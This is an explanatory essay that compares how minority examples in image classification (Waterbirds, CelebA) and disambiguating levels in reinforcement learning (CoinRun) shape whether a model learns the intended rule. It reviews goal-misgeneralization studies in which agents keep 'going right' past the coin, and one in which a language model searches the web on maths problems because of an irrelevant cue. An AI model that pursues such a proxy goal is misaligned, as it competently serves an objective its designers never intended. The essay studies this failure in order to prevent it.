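# What minority fractions in supervised learning can and cannot say about goal learning in reinforcement learning

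## Minority examples, disambiguating episodes and the terms needed to compare them

Machine-learning systems sometimes learn a rule that works on nearly all of their training data but fails outside it. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, and the faulty rule often relies on a spurious correlation, in which an input feature goes along with the answer in the training data but does not determine it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. A similar fault there, called goal misgeneralization, occurs when the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The training data for either kind of system may include a small share of cases in which the faulty rule and the right one give different results. Researchers have measured how the size of that share affects classifiers much more than how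 it affects reinforcement learning agents, so it would be useful to know how far the findings on classifiers apply to agents.

### A classifier that reads the background

The supervised example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (a gull, an albatross, a mallard) or a landbird, which here means every other species. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each kind appear on the other background.

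The bird is the core feature, because it defines the label. The background is the spurious feature, since it predicts the label only because of how the researchers assembled the pictures. Label and background together sort the pictures into four groups. The background matches the bird in the two majority groups and points to the wrong label in the two minority groups. The minority fraction is the share of the training data in the minority groups, here 5%, or about 240 of 4,795 pictures. Only 56 of the minority pictures show waterbirds on land. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version of the dataset, Waterbirds-100%, which has no minority pictures, so nothing in its training set separates "waterbird" from "picture with water in it".

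Standard training minimizes the average loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. A low average error can hide failure on a minority group. For example, a classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background would be wrong on just 5% of data mixed like the training set, but it would get every minority picture wrong. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) therefore judge a model by its worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group.

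worst-group error = max over groups g of (share of pictures in g that the model labels wrongly)

This number is 100% for the classifier that uses only the background. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, partly so that the rare groups contain enough pictures to measure.

### An agent that runs to the right

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the obstacles in between kills the character. In the version that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, the obstacles are saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The only reward comes from the coin. Play ends when the character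 takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps; an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. Each level is one layout of platforms, crates and obstacles, generated at random by a program. The supply of levels is practically unlimited, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this game to test what an agent has learned to pursue. In the training levels, the coin is always against the wall at the right-hand end and is worth 10 points. The reward function rewards the intended goal, "get the coin". "Go right" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earns the same reward in training. In the test levels, the coin is at a random place that the character can reach. An agent that has learned to go right will still dodge the saws there, but it may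 run straight past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. If the agent merely gets stuck, they call it a failure of capability generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds two points that matter for the comparison with classifiers. It uses "goal" to describe behaviour, so the model need not represent the goal internally. Goal misgeneralization can also arise when the training feedback is entirely correct. The CoinRun agent was never rewarded for reaching the wall, just as the label "landbird" referred to the bird and not the forest behind it.

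*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the cases where the proxy goal and the intended goal can call for different behavior. A level is disambiguating (the paper's term is "distinguishing") by a margin C if at least one way of playing that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable result under the intended goal. If every way of playing that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly does no worse on that level than one that pursues the intended goal. The disambiguating share, α, is the probability that a level drawn for training is disambiguating. CoinRun with the coin fixed at the right has α = 0, which makes it the counterpart of Waterbirds-100%.

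The words "at least one" are needed because a coin at a random spot may lie on the path that a right-running agent takes anyway, in which case the agent collects it by accident. The share of training levels with a randomly placed coin is therefore an upper estimate of α. Langosco and colleagues allow for accidental collection in their tests by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

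With that caution, α looks very much like a minority fraction. If α is 5% and the proxy goal earns nothing in the disambiguating levels, an agent pursuing the proxy still collects about 95% of the available reward. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the background still reaches about 95% training accuracy when 5% of the training examples are minority examples.

### Policies, returns and critics

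A few more terms describe how the CoinRun agent learns. Its policy is the rule that turns what it currently sees into probabilities for each possible action; in practice the rule is a neural network. One playing of a level from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in the usual way, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1:

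G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999. A 10-point coin 50 steps away then adds about 9.5 to the return, and one 500 steps away adds about 6.1, so the agent has only a modest incentive to be quick.

Many methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the return that the current policy will get from a given situation. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return averaged over the policy's choices in the same situation. Roughly, it is how much the actual return exceeds the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 8 at some point in a level and the agent goes on to get 8.1, the advantage is small and training changes the policy only slightly. If the agent instead hits a saw and gets 0, the advantage is about −8, and training makes the actions that led there less likely. Methods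 use a critic to reduce noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the basic formula for improving a policy is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance, and that advantages give a steadier signal than raw returns.

With on-policy sampling, a method learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy method can also use old recordings or human demonstrations. Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common on-policy method with a critic.

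### The two training loops

The table shows one round of training in each example. The classifier uses the settings of the standard training runs in the 2019 Waterbirds paper, and the agent uses those of Langosco and colleagues.

| Step | Waterbirds classifier | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Researchers fix 4,795 pictures and their labels | Researchers fix the reward rule and, usually, 100,000 levels |
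| 1. Gathering data | The program draws a batch of 128 pictures | The current policy plays 256 steps in each of many parallel copies of the game |
| 2. Output | One answer per picture, with no effect on the next picture | One action per step, which changes what the agent sees next |
| 3. Feedback | The correct label for every picture | A number at every step, zero everywhere except at the coin |
| 4. What it refers to | That picture | Everything the agent did on the way there |
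| 5. Update | The program adjusts the network to lower the average loss on the batch | The program computes advantages, makes actions with positive advantages likelier, and corrects the critic |
| 6. Afterwards | The pictures return to the pool, for 300 passes in all | After three passes the program discards the data and the changed policy plays on, for 200 million steps in all |

The first difference is who chooses the data. People chose all of the classifier's data before training began, so a batch of 128 contains about six minority pictures on average throughout training, whatever the model has learned. In CoinRun, people choose only the levels (drawing them from a fixed distribution is called domain randomization), and the policy determines which parts of a level the agent sees. If the character dies at the second saw, it never reaches a coin beyond it in that episode. So α determines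 how often an agent starts a disambiguating level, but not how often it reaches the point where going right and getting the coin require different actions.

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning also give different kinds of feedback. The label on a picture of a gull in a forest gives the right answer, and so marks the answer of a classifier that relies on the background as wrong. A reward only scores what the agent did. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls this evaluative feedback and points out that a learner who gets it has to try alternatives and compare the results. When a right-running agent passes the coin and gets stuck at the wall, the episode times out and gives zero reward. The agent also gets zero for falling into a chasm, so the reward doesn't show that it failed by missing the coin.

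Feedback is much more frequent in supervised learning than in CoinRun. The model receives a label every time it sees a picture, so over 300 passes the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land alone supply 16,800 labelled presentations. A CoinRun episode gives a reward at most once, at its end, after perhaps several hundred actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this sparse reward.

The learner must still work out which of those several hundred actions deserve the credit, a problem known as credit assignment. Barto notes that this would be simple if each action brought an evaluation of that action alone. A classifier is roughly in this situation. In general, though, actions have delayed consequences, and the feedback evaluates all of the learner's past behaviour at once. The critic is meant to divide up the credit, but it is a network trained on the same episodes, nearly all of which had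 the coin at the right-hand end.

Shah and colleagues still describe both kinds of training in one framework. Training picks a function from inputs (pictures or observations) to outputs (labels or actions) that scores well on the training data. Two functions may both score well there and still behave differently later. Which one training picks depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training method, and on chance. In this framework, minority pictures and disambiguating episodes both lower the score of the unintended function.

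But a footnote in the same paper shows how a careless comparison would go wrong. In many reinforcement-learning methods, the "dataset" consists of single transitions, each made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. A level can produce anywhere from a handful to a thousand of these training examples, depending on how the agent plays, so 2% of levels may be more or less than 2% of the data.

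If a few per cent of minority pictures are enough to make a classifier look at the bird, a few per cent of disambiguating levels might also be enough to make an agent go for the coin. One well-known CoinRun experiment suggests this, since randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's failure to pursue it. But the comparison may not hold, because an agent's habits can create correlations between what it sees and the reward it gets. This effect, called policy confounding, has no counterpart in a fixed set of photographs.

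## What supervised learning found about how small a minority can be

The minority fraction at which classifiers start to use the core feature depends on how noisy each feature is, how large the model is, how many minority examples there are in total and how long training runs. Researchers worked out most of this between 2020 and 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed some of it and narrowed the rest.

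### How informative the spurious feature is

With photographs of birds it is hard to make the background clearer or the bird noisier by a known amount. For their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset in which they could set both. It has 3,000 training points and a majority share of 0.9, which leaves 300 minority points. Each point is a list of 200 numbers. The first hundred are noisy copies of the label (+1 or −1) and make up the core feature. The other hundred are noisy copies of a spurious attribute, which equals the label in the majority groups and has the opposite sign in the minority groups. The noise has a variance of 100 in the core numbers and 1 in the spurious ones. The ratio of the two is the spurious-core information ratio:

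r = σ²(core) / σ²(spurious) = 100 / 1 = 100

Averaging the hundred core numbers gives a signal of ±1 with noise of standard deviation 1, so a classifier that uses only this average is wrong about 16% of the time in every group. Averaging the spurious numbers recovers the spurious attribute almost perfectly, so a classifier that uses only that average is wrong only on the minority, which is 10% of the points. Its overall error is therefore lower than the core classifier's, but would be higher if the minority fraction were 20%. The break-even minority fraction equals the core classifier's error rate, which depends on the noise in the core feature. If the core feature were wrong 2% of the time, the break-even fraction would be 2% instead of 16%.

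The models were logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into probabilities) on random combinations of the 200 numbers, and more combinations made a larger model. Sagawa and colleagues upweighted the minority by multiplying each group's loss so that all groups counted equally. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large ones levelled off at around 55%. Larger size did harm only when the majority share and r were both high. With equal groups, large models did better than every small one. Adding noise to the spurious numbers, which lowers r, also shrank the disadvantage of large models, and small models did better only when r was 1 or more. Changing r had little effect on small models, though a larger majority share hurt them too.

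Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend this to training without upweighting, which is the more common case. They study linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one and compute how much the output still varies with the original label. With no penalty and enough data, this reliance averages zero. With a penalty, their upper bound on reliance is higher when the spurious feature is simpler (roughly, when more of its variation lies along a few directions) and when the core feature determines the spurious one more closely. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where more penalty means more reliance, so a developer who tunes for average performance will accept some reliance on the spurious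 feature. Finally, they prove that a simple nonlinear model (regression on random combinations of the inputs) behaves like linear regression with a penalty whose strength depends on the model's number of parameters, so model size also affects reliance.

The noise matters even with no minority. For training data without a minority, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits the worst-group error of a linear classifier into two parts: alignment with the spurious direction, which raises the error, and alignment with the core direction, which lowers it. Two datasets with the same minority fraction, even zero, can therefore produce quite different classifiers.

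### Memorizing the minority

The effect of model size also appears on real pictures. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious feature, and blond men, the smallest group, make up under 1% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network at widths from 1 to 96, again with upweighting. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. The wide networks made no training errors, yet their worst-group test error passed 60%, even as their average test error improved. They had memorized the blond men in the training set using details peculiar to each picture, and they mislabelled most of the blond men in the test set.

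Using a small model was not enough to make worst-group error low. Without upweighting, that error was above 50% on CelebA for networks of every width, and it stayed near 44% for the Waterbirds models.

The explanation that Sagawa and colleagues propose is that training favours whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorize. In the artificial dataset, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the 300 minority points. A model that uses the core feature has to memorize every point whose core numbers mislead it, which at 16% is about 480. With balanced groups the spurious rule would leave 1,500 exceptions, and the core rule would still leave 480. For a simplified linear model, they prove a version of this in terms of the squared size of the weights, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants for a given noise level, n is the number of training points and n_min the number in the minority:

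spurious rule: size ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min

core rule: size ≥ c₃ · n

Training to zero error tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so the model learns the spurious rule once n_min is small enough compared with n. Their theorem covers a minority of at most one point in 2,001. In that range, if the spurious feature is clear and the core feature is noisy, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model trained with the minority upweighted can have one below one quarter.

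This also explains why upweighting stopped working. Once a model classifies every training point correctly, it can push the loss towards zero by scaling up its parameters, and multiplying a near-zero loss by 100 changes very little. Training then converges to the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, and those points are the same however the groups are weighted. Subsampling randomly deletes pictures from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. That removes most of the examples that a model using the core rule would have had to memorize. On CelebA, a wide network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrow network trained on all the data. Its average error was also slightly lower (11.1% compared with 11.3%).

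*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) limits how far this result reaches. It studies last-layer retraining, in which developers keep a trained network fixed and refit only its final layer, often with too few parameters to fit every example. Upweighting works there if the weight is larger than usual. The paper's theory concerns a rare class rather than a rare group. If the rare class is 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 4 (80% divided by 20%), but the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is 7. For a moderately clear signal, the paper's formulas then give an error of about 5.5% with upweighting and 9.1% with subsampling, which discards data. Subsampling may therefore lose its advantage when a model can't memorize its exceptions.

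There is also evidence of memorization inside trained networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image network on Waterbirds without upweighting, then switched off the few channels with the largest gradients. Switching off at most three channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on a minority group, but by at most about 2 on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority group hardly changed, as one would expect if those channels stored particular pictures.

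That network mislabelled more than half of the landbirds on water even in training, so memorization can explain only part of its errors on them. Its accuracy on this group was 48% in training and 36% in testing, and memorization may account for the 12-point gap.

A cleaner test takes away the means of memorizing. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) gave a model a core feature that always matches the label and a stronger spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time. When the inputs contained nothing else, the model used the spurious feature at first, then switched to the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. When each input also carried its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorize the minority and never switched. A 10% minority was therefore enough only without the noise. Bayat and colleagues prove that, in the limit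 of a very large dataset, this failure can occur with any minority fraction below 49.9% if the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is strong enough. The core feature here was slower to learn than the spurious one but no noisier, so memorization can do harm even without the noise gap of the 2020 experiments. For agents, a steady supply of new levels might prevent this kind of memorization.

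### Count and fraction

In the artificial dataset the total stayed at 3,000, so the number of minority points rose and fell with their share. The two come apart in Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, which asks how well any method could possibly do. The test data contain both groups in equal parts. The excess error is the amount by which a trained classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. When the minority is a rare class, every method has some problem on which

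excess error ≥ 1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

The number of majority examples does not appear. Even with unlimited majority data, a learner would not know which inputs the rare class tends to produce.

A dataset of 2,000 examples with 100 in the minority and a dataset of 2 million with 100,000 in the minority both have a minority fraction of 5%. The second has 1,000 times as many minority examples, so its bound is 10 times lower. Adding 198,000 majority examples to the first dataset would lower its minority fraction to 0.05% without changing the bound. The bound is tiny (less than 0.04 percentage points for 100 minority examples), so it is useful for showing how fast error can fall, not for predicting how large the error will be. Chatterji and colleagues also prove that a simple method that subsamples the majority achieves the same rate, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor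 in the worst case.

Waterbirds fits a second version of the theorem better, in which the two groups differ in their inputs and not in how labels follow from inputs. Let τ be the overlap between the groups, from 0 when they share no inputs to 1 when they are identical:

excess error ≥ 1 / (200 · [n_min · (2 − τ) + n_maj · τ]^(1/3))

Majority examples now help in proportion to the overlap, so they count for little unless τ is well above n_min/n_maj, which is about 0.05 in Waterbirds. But the theorem is pessimistic because it treats the input as a single number and assumes only that the label probabilities change smoothly with it. A network that has learned to recognize a gull's beak on water may be able to use what it learned on land. The results that Chatterji and colleagues collected for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, suggest that such sharing can matter. Subsampling reached a worst-group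 accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method. On Waterbirds and CelebA, subsampling was within about 2 points of the best method.

Their own experiment separates the minority's count from its fraction more directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points. Adding only cats, which lowers the minority fraction but leaves its count unchanged, had little or no effect and sometimes did slight harm. Adding five cats for every dog kept the fraction at one sixth and raised accuracy about as much as adding only dogs (within 2 points), so the count accounted for most of the gain. But they trained these networks with upweighting and early stopping, both of which protect against a large majority.

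Without such protection, the fraction still matters. Subsampling CelebA added no blond men, yet it cut the worst-group error of wide networks from over 60% to 15.1%. The count therefore limits how well any method can do, and the fraction affects how close a particular method gets to that limit. Stromberg and colleagues also found that their upweighting can equalize the errors only if the number of examples in the rare class exceeds half the number of inputs to the final layer. With 512 inputs, that means more than 256 examples, however large the rest of the dataset is.

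### How a strong correlation delays learning

The results so far describe what a network has learned by the end of training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) measured how long that learning takes. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label is the product of ten particular entries. This product is the core feature, and it is hard to learn. The spurious feature, the product of four other entries, is easier to learn and agrees with the label in a chosen share of the examples. A small two-layer network trains on fresh examples throughout, so it has no fixed set to memorize. The paper counts the training rounds until the network's answers reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data.

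Weak and moderate correlations made little difference. Learning time began to rise noticeably when the two features agreed in about 80% of examples, a minority fraction of 20%. For products like these, learning became much slower past 90% agreement. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. But with a fixed training set of 40,000 examples, strong correlations left the network clearly worse at the end of training.

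Part of the delay follows from the loss function. Let m be the minority fraction. A network that has learned only the spurious feature does best by giving a probability of 1 − m to the label that this feature indicates. Its remaining error is then m on each majority example and 1 − m on each minority example. The push towards the core feature is proportional to that error, so the majority contributes (1 − m) · m in total and the minority m · (1 − m). Together they give 2m(1 − m), whereas without any spurious correlation the figure would be ½. The core feature's gradient thus shrinks by the factor

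4m(1 − m)

which is 0.64 at a minority fraction of 20%, 0.36 at 10%, 0.19 at 5% and 0.04 at 1%. The minority supplies half of the remaining push however small it is, but the whole push gets weaker.

This factor falls smoothly, so it can't account for a threshold by itself. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes. At the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious feature grows with the correlation and exceeds the core feature's gradient only once the correlation is strong enough. A strong correlation also makes the parts of the network that have learned the spurious feature hard to retrain. The threshold probably depends on the task, since a spurious feature nearly as complicated as the core feature also slows learning, but by a different amount. Prior training changes the threshold too. Image networks pretrained on other pictures were much less sensitive to the correlation,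 while networks trained from random weights failed to learn the birds in Waterbirds at all.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, have since proved part of this picture for a complete training run. Their core feature depends on whether two entries of the input are equal, and the spurious feature is a single entry. The network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. As it becomes confident on the majority, learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. If the minority fraction shrinks towards zero fast enough as inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, after about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature if there were no spurious one. They have only preliminary evidence for a constant minority fraction. As in the earlier experiments,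 the network seems to learn the core feature eventually, without forgetting the spurious one.

Minority examples also differ from one another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives how fast a model's margin (its confidence in the right label) changes on each example in a simplified setting. In that setting, the margin's growth always slows down on majority examples, but on a minority example it may speed up or slow down, depending on how strongly the example shows each feature. Describing a minority by its fraction or count assumes that all its examples are equal, which is only roughly right even for classifiers.

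### Four lessons to test on agents

1. **Informativeness.** The minority fraction a classifier needs depends on how clear and how simple the spurious feature is compared with the core feature.
2. **Memorization.** A model that can memorize its exceptions may fit every minority example and still use the spurious feature. Upweighting the minority then does little, while removing majority examples can help.
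3. **Count.** The number of minority examples limits what any method can achieve, even when their share stays the same.
4. **Delay.** A stronger correlation slows the learning of the core feature, with a sharp rise past a threshold that varies with the task. With limited data or training time, the delay can become a lasting failure.

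## The view that goal learning obeys the same rules

The policy network in CoinRun resembles the Waterbirds classifier. Both read pixels, learn by gradient descent, and can score well by following the easier of two features that nearly always agree. If the four lessons describe neural networks in general, it should matter little whether training optimizes label accuracy or coins collected. A designer could then treat disambiguating levels much as a dataset builder treats minority pictures.

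Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can resemble the failures of classifiers that use unreliable features, since both learners do well on the training distribution and go wrong outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues liken it to shortcut learning, a broader term for reliance on such features, except that the agent's shortcut is a reward function and not just a way of acting. They also follow research on spurious correlations in assuming that the feedback in the rare cases is correct.

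On this view, the same conditions make both classifiers and agents more likely to learn the wrong rule, and a small share of counterexamples can correct both. Neither paper goes further and argues that a share measured on classifiers should hold for agents, and nor do the reports of later experiments on agents.

### Signs of the same mechanism in agents

Some of the support comes from agents that could learn to rely on either of two features. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, then trained copies of them on a second object. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent first trained to reach red crosses would learn less about rings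 from red rings than an agent whose first object was neither red nor a ring. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. The factor 4m(1 − m) describes a similar effect in classifiers, where a spurious feature that already predicts most labels leaves little gradient for the core feature.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied the group framework from the 2019 Waterbirds paper to reinforcement learning. They trained a language model to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, so searching helped, and half were mathematical. The factual questions included an instruction to put the final answer between a particular pair of tags, a cue that had no bearing on which tool was needed. The researchers then added the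 cue to new maths problems and measured how much more often the model searched the web.

Training with the cue on factual questions only raised the search rate on a set of hard maths problems from 1.7% to 23.4%. Yang and colleagues then varied the share of cued training questions that were mathematical, which is a kind of minority fraction.

| Share of cued training questions that were mathematical | Extra searches on hard maths problems (points) | Extra searches on easier maths problems (points) |
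|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears somewhere between 20% and 30%. That is close to the 20% at which Qiu and colleagues' networks began to learn more slowly, but the agreement probably means little. Their networks did eventually learn the core feature, whereas Yang and colleagues stopped after 30 training steps, or about two passes through the questions, so a delay and a lasting failure would look the same. The table also covers only one cue, with one training run per row, and the paper leaves open whether the threshold holds for other cues or larger runs. The model also learned a habit of using a tool, which is not quite a goal. An unnecessary search often does no harm, because the model can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. The experiment does show that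 reinforcement learning can produce a threshold like the one seen in classifiers.

### Why a proxy can survive training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn the likeness into a theorem. They treat training as a mixture of two kinds of level:

training levels = (1 − α) · ordinary levels + α · disambiguating levels

Returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no return on an ordinary level, but it can lose more than the margin C on a disambiguating one. Since training seldom finds the best policy, the theorem counts a policy as near-optimal if its average return is within an optimization slack, ε, of the best possible.

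By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one near-optimal policy pursues the proxy perfectly on every level. If a share β of deployment levels are disambiguating, that policy falls more than βC short of the best average return in deployment.

The proof starts with a policy that is always best for the proxy but does badly under the intended goal on the disambiguating levels. Let B₁ be the best average return on ordinary levels and B₂ the best average return on disambiguating levels.

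best policy: (1 − α) · B₁ + α · B₂

proxy policy: at least (1 − α) · B₁ + α · 0

shortfall: at most α · B₂, and so at most α

The first terms are equal because pursuing the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels. The shortfall can't exceed α, so if α ≤ ε the policy is near-optimal. In deployment, the policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and more than C on each disambiguating level, so its average loss is more than βC.

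Suppose α is 0.02 and the best policy gets a return of 1 on every level. The proxy policy then gets at least 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, so a training run that ends within 0.02 of the best return may end with the proxy policy. If every level in deployment is disambiguating and C is 0.5, that policy loses more than half of the available return.

The same calculation applies to a classifier that uses only the background, with accuracy in place of return. If 2% of the pictures are minority pictures, the classifier gets all of those wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 98%. It would pass a test that requires only 98% accuracy, even though its worst-group error is 100%.

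The proof doesn't depend on actions, episodes or delayed rewards. It would hold for any learner whose training score is an average over cases, so it supports the comparison well, but for the same reason it can't show how agents differ from classifiers. It also gives no usable number, because developers don't know ε before training and the theorem doesn't rule out misgeneralization when α is larger than ε.

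The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the proxy policy gets a return of 0 on disambiguating levels. If the policy instead loses an average of d on those levels, its shortfall is α · d. A proxy that often happens to reach the intended goal can therefore remain near-optimal at a higher α.

### Random coins in 2% of levels

The best-known evidence that a small share can be enough for an agent comes from CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on versions of the game that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly instead of at the right-hand end. They counted how often the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level (goal misgeneralization), using test levels with randomly placed coins. They also counted how often it died or got stuck before reaching either one (capability failure), using the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.

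Goal misgeneralization was far less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins than when none did, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work on the forum LessWrong, drew one comment on this result. The commenter, adamShimi, read the graph as showing a fall to about a third of the original rate. The researchers tried no share between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

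adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. His guess was that a few random coins might teach the agent that going right is not enough before it is competent to do anything more complicated. The rise matters for reading the main result, because an agent that falls into a chasm can't run past the coin to the end of the level. A clumsier agent would therefore show less goal misgeneralization without caring any more about coins. But clumsiness could explain the whole fall to a third only if the agent died or got stuck in two thirds of the levels where it would otherwise have run past the coin. The separate measure of capability failure is there to expose this. It is a cleaner check in the published paper than in the forum version, which describes both failures as measured on levels with random coins.

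An agent that ignores coins will still run into some that lie directly in its way, so Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to set a baseline for such an agent. Even the agents trained without any randomly placed coins misgeneralized less often than this baseline, so they may have been slightly drawn to the visible coin.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) again measured how often the coin is collected by accident, using a different baseline. They trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping or pressing down, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, and they show it jumping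 against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Their figures differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

These figures make the 2% result more surprising. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 59% of the random levels, it loses at most 41% of the return there. With random coins in 2% of levels, d is at most 0.41 and the shortfall is

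α · d = 0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008

Going right would therefore have earned more than 99% of the available reward, but training still moved most of the agents' behaviour away from it.

Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement in another way. In their replication of CoinRun, they placed the training coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. Nearly every training level differed from the original layout, but only slightly. Many small displacements worked about as well as a few large ones, so the share of changed levels is not the only thing that matters.

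### Whether the random levels came all at once

A share of 2% could mean that random-coin levels were spread throughout training, like minority pictures in shuffled batches, or that they were grouped together at some point. adamShimi asked on the forum whether the runs with random coins were chosen at random or were always the first or the last, but no other comment in the thread answers the question. Both accounts describe the setting as how often the coin is placed randomly, which fits mixing throughout, but neither is explicit about it.

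The order of the levels could matter a great deal. Two per cent of the 200 million training steps is 4 million steps, and Brown and Young needed only 3 million to train an agent to reach its object in their much simpler mazes. If all 4 million steps on random-coin levels came at the end, they would amount to a second stage of training with α = 1, and a designer could learn little from its success about what a small fraction spread evenly through training can do.

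If one kind of CoinRun level came in a block at the beginning instead of being mixed with the rest, that would also be a different experiment. Brown and Young found that what an agent valued after the first stage persisted through the second, and that reversing the order of two related goals could change the final preferences significantly. This problem doesn't arise when a classifier is trained on shuffled pictures. Until someone confirms that the CoinRun levels were mixed, the comparison with minority fractions depends on assuming that they were, which is the more natural reading of the text.

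### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 allows the near-optimal policies to include one that pursues the proxy, and they always include one that pursues the intended goal. Whether training finds the first or the second depends on inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some solutions to others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterize whether misgeneralization is possible and do not model this bias.

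CoinRun shows that an outcome the theorem allows can still be unlikely. Ignoring the coin would lower an agent's return by 0.8%, and an agent that dies or gets stuck in at least one level in a hundred is already further than that from the best return. The theorem therefore allows such an agent to ignore the coin, yet the agents trained with 2% random coins mostly stopped ignoring it. One likely reason is that ε combines all of an agent's mistakes, while gradient descent can reduce them separately. An agent may get better at collecting coins while it is still bad at dodging saws.

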